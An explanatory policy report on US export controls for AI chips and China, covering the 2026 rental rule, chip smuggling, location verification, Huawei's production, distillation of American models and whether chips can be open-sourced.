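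The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the remote access rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen such a case before. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

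A reasonable argument for leaving rental unrestricted is that the owner of a rented chip can disconnect the customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back a chip sold to China. Rental also keeps the revenue and the hardware outside China. On this view, a government that lets Nvidia sell H200s to Chinese buyers but forbids them to rent H200s in Malaysia is restricting the less risky option. The counterargument is that Chinese companies could rent better chips than they could buy, including Blackwell models, and that a customer disconnected after a training run still has the trained model. This is convincing for large training runs on the newest chips, but much weaker for H200s, which Chinese companies can apply to own under the January rule.

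The rule's legal basis may also be challenged. Morrison Foerster describes its statements about past rentals as significant but contestable, because companies had relied for years on the opinion that remote access was not an export. Congress could settle the point with the Remote Access Security Act, which would write control over remote access into the export law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) lists it as pending. The paper also points to a gap in the new rule. A Chinese company can build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, since chips that stay in the country are never exported.

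### The first weeks of the rental rule

Nvidia had started to limit the rental trade before the rule appeared. On 9 November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners had to rent at least 51 per cent of their capacity to non-Chinese customers.

Sellers have since imposed stricter limits than either Nvidia or the government. According to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), sellers have told AI chip rental companies that they will supply no chips if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. The law would allow up to 12 million TPP, but a seller has little reason to use that allowance, because it would gain only a few hundred sales and would bear the penalty if a customer's total exceeded the limit.

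The market reacted within days. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips went up for sale, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres began seeking American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 per cent in a month. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks have paused loans for related projects. This strongly suggests that the rental trade was large and that the rule is reducing it. It doesn't show how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, because some of them may have moved to smaller providers or bought smuggled chips.

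Smuggling becomes more profitable as legal routes close. Downing reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s even before the rule took effect. If prices fall outside China and rise inside it, smugglers can buy chips for less and sell them for more.

### Chip factories

The controls would achieve little if a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have TSMC make it under another company's name. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made processor in an AI product from the Chinese technology company Huawei, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made a matching chip for a different Chinese designer, which denied any link to Huawei.

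A factory has trouble detecting such an order because it receives a pattern to print and may not know what the finished product will do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by putting the burden of proof on the exporter. When a factory or packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs to the strictest category and needs a licence. The exporter can overcome this presumption in three ways, summarised in an April notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In the first two, BIS has either approved the chip's designer by name or authorised it under set criteria. In the third, an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. Packagers are well placed to check because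 they handle the finished silicon and see whether high-bandwidth memory goes next to it.

The November 2026 rule removes some of these options for designers in places where advanced chips need a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. A Singapore company with an innocent design for a phone or network chip may face more paperwork because of its location. BIS evidently considers this acceptable because the rule makes front companies harder to use. Only a few advanced factories operate outside China, so officials can supervise them much more easily than the thousands of companies that resell servers.

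### How many restricted chips reach China?

A typical smuggler sets up or pays a company in a country that can buy chips freely, orders servers for a data centre there and sends them on to China with false papers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and the shipping papers misdescribed the goods. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

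Prosecutors uncover only some of the smuggling, so analysts have tried to estimate the total. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis give a far higher figure for the total so far, writing that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A cluster of H100s draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so this would be roughly 1.2 million H100s, or fewer chips if many are newer and draw more power. For comparison, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.7 million.

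Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. Chinese customs report 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so only China counts a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as trade between the two. The same customs code also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that AI chips don't account for the whole gap, but they think chips account for a meaningful part of it.

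The servers' prices are more telling evidence. Servers arriving in China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one with eight advanced AI chips. These figures should not include licensed H200s, because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, with 220,000 chips in total.

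Those chips would draw less than a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts, or somewhat more if they are mostly Blackwells. The rest of the estimate covers earlier years and other routes, including re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. For that part they rely on private data, which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Based on the trade figures, smuggling very likely runs to billions of dollars a year. The 1.5-gigawatt total could be right, but outsiders can't check it.

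Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and that the largest systems were too heavy and complex to smuggle. The Justice Department's case disproves the first claim. The second is partly right, because a full rack of Blackwell chips weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling and skilled maintenance, but smugglers can choose smaller servers with eight chips each.

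### The case of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, is the best-known subject of these suspicions. It separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and quickly became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. According to Stan, US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had inspected the company's sites and found no diversion.

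Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout, but renting out chips located in Malaysia or Indonesia to Chinese customers was generally legal until 19 November 2026, as long as the company that owned the chips was not Chinese. An inspector could investigate illegal shipments by counting the chips in Megaspeed's data centres and comparing their serial numbers with the sales records. This would not show who was using the chips over the internet or who ultimately controlled the company.

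Because deals can be this large, a few investigations could also matter a lot. At $50,000 per chip, roughly the price implied by the trade figures, $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips, more than the Center for a New American Security's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. If large buyers account for most of the trade, BIS could focus on them instead of watching every reseller.

### Catching smugglers

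BIS has few people to enforce the chip controls. The Center for a New American Security found that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia. Officers can visit a buyer and ask to see the chips, but a visit only proves that the chips were there that day.

The maximum penalties are severe. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a person who knowingly breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit of half the value of each shipment that gets through and pays the maximum civil fine when caught. Smuggling then loses money on average only if the authorities catch more than one shipment in five. If they usually settle for a fine equal to half the value, they have to catch more than one in two. Prison is an added risk for people whom American police can arrest, but many of those involved live in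 China or in countries that may not extradite them.

The cheapest way to improve enforcement is probably to make Nvidia and the server makers do more of it, since they know their customers and have more staff than BIS. The November rule does some of this by requiring them to investigate who owns and uses a data centre. The companies' reaction suggests that the threat of a scandal or of losing access to American chips works faster than fines.

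### Proving where a chip is

A more ambitious idea is to have the chips help prove their location. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already contain a secret cryptographic key that they can use to sign a message and prove their identity. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes.

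Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer returns after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 400 kilometres:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds could be in Malaysia but not in China. Its owner can delay the response, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the method is much harder to fool than GPS, whose signals an owner can imitate. The landmarks must be near the chips, though, because a response after 20 milliseconds allows a distance of 2,000 kilometres, enough to reach from Singapore to the southern edge of China.

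Congress has been considering a location-verification requirement for advanced chips since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require this verification before export. Exporters would also have to report any credible information that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it. The bill would also have the government study further security features. In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own location software, which customers could choose to install. The software may help honest data centres keep track of their equipment, but smugglers would not install it.

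Opponents fear that such a mechanism would become a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to control or spy on a chip. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no back doors or "kill switches", because hackers would eventually find them. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in 1993 that gave the authorities built-in access. A researcher soon found a way around its safeguards, and the project collapsed.

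The comparison is a good argument against remote shutdown but a poor one against measuring location. A chip can sign a random number to help verify its location without revealing its data or accepting outside commands. The software can be public so that buyers can check what it does. But a government might later extend the system, and the bill's proposed study of further features gives buyers some reason to expect that. Congress could reduce this fear by forbidding remote shutdown in the same law.

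If existing keys are secure enough, the method requires a software update and a modest number of landmarks, which would cost very little compared with the chips. New hardware would take much longer, since Ansari's timetable for monitoring devices runs into the 2030s. Nobody has publicly shown how well the existing keys would resist a determined state that has the chip in hand. An attacker who extracted a key could place an impostor near the landmark to answer on the chip's behalf.

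The loss of buyers' trust is the most serious of the three objections, because it can happen whether or not a back door exists. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. If customers in the Gulf or South-East Asia come to share the suspicion, some will prefer Chinese chips even if they are slower. Supporters of verification reply that the current rules are worse for these customers. BIS now treats whole countries as suspect, so an honest data centre in Malaysia needs a licence because of what its neighbours might do. BIS could offer faster approval to data centres that can prove where their chips are. That would benefit buyers, but the rule of November 2026 contains no such offer, and they have little reason to accept monitoring until one exists.

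Location verification would work best against the smuggling of new chips in large numbers. If a thousand chips in Johor stopped responding, BIS would know where to send an inspector. It would do nothing about chips already in China, whose owners would refuse the update. It would also miss remote use, because a chip in Malaysia responds the same way whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

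## Have the controls slowed China, or sped up its own chip industry?

The controls have probably done both. Chinese AI developers have far less computing power than American ones and say they are short of it, although their best models are only months behind. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is making nearly twice as many as in 2025, partly for companies that would rather have bought Nvidia's. It is harder to establish how much of this the controls caused, because China was trying to replace American chips before the controls began.

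### Denial and dependence

The case for denying China Nvidia's chips is that it can't make enough good AI chips itself, so its developers are left with weaker models and its armed forces with less AI. Amodei and Gregory Allen of CSIS both argue this, as does *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, which calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

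The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips concerns the longer term. Chinese companies that can buy American chips write their software for them, which deprives Huawei of the customers and revenue it needs to improve. Blocking those sales shifts the spending to Chinese chips, and so finances a competitor that may one day sell to the rest of the world. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made this argument for years (Ng, *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*, 2026). In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

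Some of President Trump's advisers apply the same reasoning to other countries. David Sacks wrote that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to the developing world, and that the United States would lose there unless its own products were as easy to buy. Sriram Krishnan's version was "Winning the AI race = market share." AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes both men and argues against them.

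Both sides have money at stake. Huang estimated that China was worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers for chips as well as customers, and American AI companies can't get as many chips as they want, as AI Frontiers points out.

The two predictions can both be true, because one is mostly about the next few years and the other about the next decade. They also concern different controls. The United States restricts finished chips, and it and its allies restrict the machines and memory China needs to make its own. Allen describes the 2022 rules as an attempt to stop China from both buying and making advanced chips. The dependence argument is an objection to withholding finished chips, so a government that accepted it could sell H200s to China and still withhold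 lithography machines.

Some supporters of sales also hope that China's dependence on US supply would give Washington leverage. But that leverage comes from Washington's ability to cut off the supply, and a buyer who expects a cutoff will look for another supplier. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's Foreign Ministry, told Ng that China would learn from tighter controls that the US "cannot be relied upon".

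### How much computing power China has

About 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so China's share would be somewhat under two million. An earlier Epoch AI dataset of large clusters put China's share higher, at 15 per cent in May 2025, but it covered only a fraction of the world's clusters.

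The gap between the largest sites is even wider. A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The controls can't explain the whole difference, because Chinese companies also have less money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *US vs China*, a web page based on Stanford's figures. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would probably own fewer chips even if Nvidia could sell to them freely. But the investment figures leave out state funding, and the low revenue partly results from the chip shortage, since a company with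 too few chips can't serve many customers.

China would have had even less computing power if the United States had fully enforced its rules. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

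| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, Ascend 950 and B300, trillions | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, Ascend 950DT and B300, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips have on average about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's. These are estimates from a model of the supply chain, but even at their upper end, the total computing power of Huawei's chips is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

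High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it from foreign makers. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, about 510,000 depend on memory from this stockpile or from smugglers. Another 750,000 use slower, cheaper memory, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output in 2028 would equal about a million H100s, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

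SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about the processors themselves. It estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make tens of millions a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. The two analyses are compatible, because a processor without fast memory sits idle much of the time. Together they imply that Huawei's output could rise quickly if Chinese memory makers solved their problems. Under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is more than ten times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

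Huawei's processors are weaker than Nvidia's mainly because SMIC, which makes them, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. The Ascend 950 therefore does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Chinese practitioners put Huawei's chips about two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

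The gap in hardware may have grown since the controls began. In 2023 Allen wrote for CSIS that before October 2022 the Chinese designers Biren and Cambricon were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia in the quality of their designs. Epoch AI now puts Huawei three to four years behind and expects it to stay that far behind until at least 2030. The comparison is rough because it involves different companies, and Allen supports the controls. But a growing gap is what one would expect if capable Chinese designers had lost access to advanced factories.

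The best evidence for the opposite view comes from software. Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, a software platform that AI developers have tested and improved for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but the run failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

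Controls can help Huawei fix this by pushing Chinese developers onto its chips, where they find faults and report them to Huawei. Chinese developers may also share more about their models with Huawei than American ones share with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage, and that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can. Subsidies could not easily have brought Huawei such demanding customers, so this may be the most lasting harm the controls do to the United States.

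### What China can train on its own chips

In June 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was possible. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 48 billion. Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

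6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

At a plausible speed, 50,000 older Huawei chips could finish that in about 33 days, so Meituan's account is believable, though nobody outside the company can confirm it. LongCat performs about as well as American companies' smaller, cheaper models, and well below those companies' best models.

The same analysis finds that Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in running models than in training them. Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of Huawei's best chip. It serves users about three times as fast and trains a large model eight to ten times as fast.

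A training run on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's best chips, or about five days on the same number of GB300s. Including the experiments before the final run, a developer would need the Huawei chips for much of a year. Huawei is making enough of them for a few such projects, but chips used for training can't serve customers at the same time. The controls therefore don't prevent China from training a good model, but they raise the cost and limit how many companies can try.

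### The shortage, as Chinese developers describe it

Chinese developers say the shortage is real. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A purported transcript of the meeting later circulated online, and The Low Down published selections in *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). Liang reportedly said DeepSeek needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000, and that the shortage would last at least three years. He considered the 16,000 equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, an estimate that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find reasonable for running models but too generous for training them.

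Junyang Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, has said that American companies may have ten to a hundred times as much computing power for research, according to Stellar Moments.

Liang's statements are good evidence of a shortage. A founder who is raising money has a reason to say that money and chips are all the company lacks, but Liang was speaking in private, was reportedly frustrated by the leak, and said things that match independent estimates of China's computing power. The statements are weaker evidence of what caused the shortage, because he complained about Huawei's limited capacity as well as the lack of American chips.

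### A smaller gap than the chips suggest

Chinese models are less far behind than the gap in computing power alone would predict. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. By the delay formula above, that gap would put China about 22 months behind if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, ten months behind at tenfold, and six months behind at fiftyfold. But the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed models by only three or four months on broad tests.

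National totals are a rough input to the formula. Several American companies share the US total and use much of it to serve customers, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs may be smaller than seven to one. Chinese developers can also learn from published research, rent or smuggle chips, and copy the outputs of American models.

Tests may also understate the gap. According to Stellar Moments, Jie Tang, a founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has argued that Chinese companies compare themselves with the models that American companies release, while the best American work stays private. But Chinese companies may be holding back models too.

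The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were in force, whatever its true size. In early 2023 the best American models led by between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. *US vs China* reports a lead of 2.7 points by March 2026 on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. Part of the drop comes from the change of test, and voters may not notice differences on hard problems. Even so, these figures count against the expectation that the controls would make Chinese models fall steadily further behind.

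### Copying answers instead of buying chips

Distillation is part of the explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month.

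At 2,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of LongCat's training data. That is too little to build a model from, so a developer still has to pay for pre-training. The copied answers are useful in post-training, where good examples of reasoning, programming and the use of software tools would otherwise take experts or large numbers of chips to produce. They can also save a developer from running experiments to find out which methods work.

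Distillation can narrow a gap without opening a lead, because the student model learns to reproduce what its teacher can already do. A student could go further by combining several teachers or by practising on problems that software can check, but such practice takes chips, which are in short supply. No public evidence shows a model overtaking its teacher this way.

The numbers come from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its competitors succeeded by copying. Anthropic inferred who was behind the accounts from patterns of use and technical traces, and outsiders can't check those inferences. DeepSeek's share also looks too small to account for much of its progress. Distillation probably helps explain why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips, but nobody has measured how much.

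### China's response to the H200

Washington's offers to sell chips to China put the dependence argument to a practical test. In August 2025 it agreed to license the H20, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October because large orders never came. VectorShift's summary attributes this to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Washington then offered the H200, which is much better than anything Huawei makes, but Beijing discouraged purchases and refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chips, according to Technopolis News.

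Some H200s did reach China. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that it assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China in the next quarter. It then shipped $2.4 billion worth of chips of the H200's generation there, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. At an assumed $30,000 each, it would be 80,000 chips, with about as much computing power as the whole Horinger data centre and a tenth as much as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

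On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), although the United States had not withdrawn its permission. The announcement came five days after Huang resigned and a day after the Commerce Department filed its rule on renting chips abroad.

This is a problem for supporters of sales, because a buyer can't become dependent on a product it refuses. It also fits Allen's argument that Beijing would never have accepted long-term dependence. Supporters can reply that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing that Washington might cut off the supply again. Wu described a dispute within China between people who want the better American chips and those who want to rely on Chinese ones, and said each new restriction strengthens the second group.

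The refusals also weaken the claim that China is desperate for chips. Its developers clearly want them, but its officials were willing to let those developers go short to protect Huawei's market. China was therefore never likely to import three million H200s, the figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation, however many Washington allowed.

### Is this 5G again?

Supporters of exports often compare AI chips with 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Huawei sold 5G equipment to many countries on attractive terms, and American officials warned against it but had little to offer instead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said other countries passed over Western alternatives because the United States had failed to put together packages they could buy. On this view, the United States should sell AI chips widely before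 Huawei does.

AI Frontiers replies that AI chips don't tie a buyer to their maker as 5G equipment does. A network operator that buys Huawei's hardware has to use Huawei's software, while a company that buys Nvidia's chips can run any model on them. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Many Western companies run Alibaba's Qwen models on American chips. Dean Ball, the main author of President Trump's executive order on AI exports, has acknowledged that American-subsidised data centres abroad could run Chinese models.

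That is a convincing answer to the claim that selling chips spreads American models, but it is less convincing about the chips themselves, because CUDA ties developers to Nvidia. A company with years of CUDA code has to rewrite or retest much of it before it can switch. Still, this tie is looser than the one between 5G operators and their equipment suppliers. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips by April 2026, and data centres replace chips more often than operators rebuild networks, so Nvidia has to win its customers again every few years.

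The comparison also depends on Huawei having chips to export. Huawei was already one of the world's largest 5G suppliers when Washington began to object, but according to AI Frontiers, at the end of 2025 it was not exporting AI chips and could not meet demand at home. With less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, it could supply a few prominent projects abroad but not take over the market. Sacks's warning could come true in the 2030s if Chinese memory production grows fast enough.

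### What would China have done without the controls?

China's effort to replace American chips began before the controls. In 2014 the government announced more than $100 billion in subsidies for semiconductors, according to CSIS, so Huawei would have had money and political support even without the controls. The controls mainly gave it customers, but they also took away its best suppliers. Many of the processors in its leading chip of 2025 reportedly came from TSMC, and the memory came from South Korea.

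Good Chinese products are equally hard to interpret. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek's models and Huawei's 2023 phone, the Mate 60 Pro, as signs that companies adapt to controls instead of being stopped by them. It also argues that more efficient algorithms have made chips less of a chokepoint. But DeepSeek could have built a strong model if the controls had failed, if they had kept it from building an even better one, or if it had trained the model on restricted chips that got past the controls. Efficient algorithms also help American companies, which have more chips to run them on.

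Future events could separate these explanations better than the record so far.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Chinese models fall a year or more behind once rented and smuggled chips become scarce | Denial works when enforced, and leaks had hidden its effect |
| They stay a few months behind with mostly Chinese chips | Efficiency and distillation can make up for much of a shortage |
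| Huawei's output falls when its foreign memory runs out | Controls on memory hold back the Chinese industry |
| Chinese memory makers quickly fill the gap | China has found a replacement, with or without the controls' help |
| Chinese companies keep choosing Huawei when both governments let them buy Nvidia | The controls have cost Nvidia customers for good |

Other factors complicate each test. Better distillation could hide the effect of a chip shortage, for example, and a worldwide memory shortage is already helping Chinese memory makers regardless of US policy. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

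The first test may begin in 2027. If BIS enforces the rental rule once the grace period for existing data centres ends that February, the models Chinese developers start training later that year will be the first in a long time to depend mainly on chips inside China.

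## Can a chip or a model be open-sourced at all?

People who say that an advanced chip or model "cannot be open-sourced" may mean that publishing it is physically impossible, illegal, or unwise. The physical question comes first, because the other two matter only if someone is able to publish it. A company can publish everything it knows about a chip, but making the chip still requires a factory. A model's weights are a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model, though they still need chips to run it.

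### The layers of a chip

| Layer | What it is | What someone with a published copy still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The list of commands that software can give a processor | A processor that carries them out |
| Logic design | The circuits that carry out the commands, in the form of code | A layout |
| Layout files | The exact shapes to print in each layer of the chip | The factory whose process the layout fits |
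| Software | Programs that turn a developer's code into work for the chip | The chip |
| Manufacturing process | The steps, materials and settings that turn silicon into chips | Experienced engineers and the right machines |
| Machines | The equipment that prints, etches and inspects the silicon | Suppliers able to build the equipment |

Open versions of the first four layers exist. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who writes as bunnie, says in *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V* that his small business builds products around VexRiscv, an open logic design from Europe. In 2020 Google and the American chipmaker SkyWater published the design rules for one of SkyWater's processes, so anyone can draw a layout that its factory can print, though the process is about two decades old.

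Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, worked by itself for 48 hours with only open-source design software and produced a design for a chip to run a tiny language model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). The chip would measure 4 square millimetres, about a two-hundredth of the area of an H200's processor. The results come only from simulation, in which the chip generated more than 8,700 tokens a second. K3 also designed it for a generic 45-nanometre process used in teaching and research, several generations behind the processes for today's AI chips.

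Engineers draw the layout of an advanced chip for one factory's process, which limits its use to a rival. If someone leaked the layout of a Blackwell chip, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could not make the chip from it. Chinese engineers could learn from the layout, but they would have to redo much of the work for a process that makes larger and slower circuits.

Open software makes existing chips more useful. Moonshot published the low-level code that runs part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the vLLM team, which maintains open-source software for running models, adapted that code for more types of chip. An outside programmer then made it faster on the H100, and within a day the vLLM team had tested the changes on newer chips. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of its team's optimisation of such code, and that K3 could also optimise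 code for another company's chips. If models become good at this, Nvidia's CUDA software will protect it less from competitors, but they will still need factories.

The manufacturing process is harder to pass on. Suppose it has 1,000 steps. If each step ruins one chip in a thousand, only 37 per cent of the chips survive, but if each ruins one in ten thousand, 90 per cent survive. Engineers achieve that reliability by adjusting their own machines for years, and much of what they learn applies only to those machines. A written recipe would help a competitor but not replace this experience.

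Publishing technical details helps competitors least with chipmaking machines. Patents describe many parts of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, yet no other company sells one. Recent proposals in Congress therefore concentrate on equipment. A bill described by FDD (2026) would give allies such as Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to show progress in tightening their export controls on chipmaking equipment, after which the Commerce Department would step in itself.

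China's experience also suggests that factories are the main obstacle, since Huawei can design AI chips but can't get enough made. Figures in a Lawfare analysis imply that Chinese factories will make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone.

### RISC-V and the calls to restrict it

RISC-V is the best-known open layer of a chip, and some members of Congress want to restrict American work on it. It is an instruction set that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2010, and anyone can use it for free. Designers of general-purpose processors usually license an instruction set from Intel or the British company Arm. Apple licenses Arm's, for example, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Bunnie compares RISC-V to a dictionary because a company can use it in a secret design, just as people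 can write secret documents with words that everyone knows.

RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit, maintains the standard. According to CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, it has 4,600 members in 70 countries, and of its 24 premier members, 12 are based in China and 9 in the United States. Chinese companies like RISC-V because it saves them licence fees and because Washington can't order anyone to stop licensing it to them. But it doesn't make them independent of American companies, which dominate the software that engineers use to design chips, whichever instruction set they choose (Che, 2022, *China bets on open source RISC-V for chip design*).

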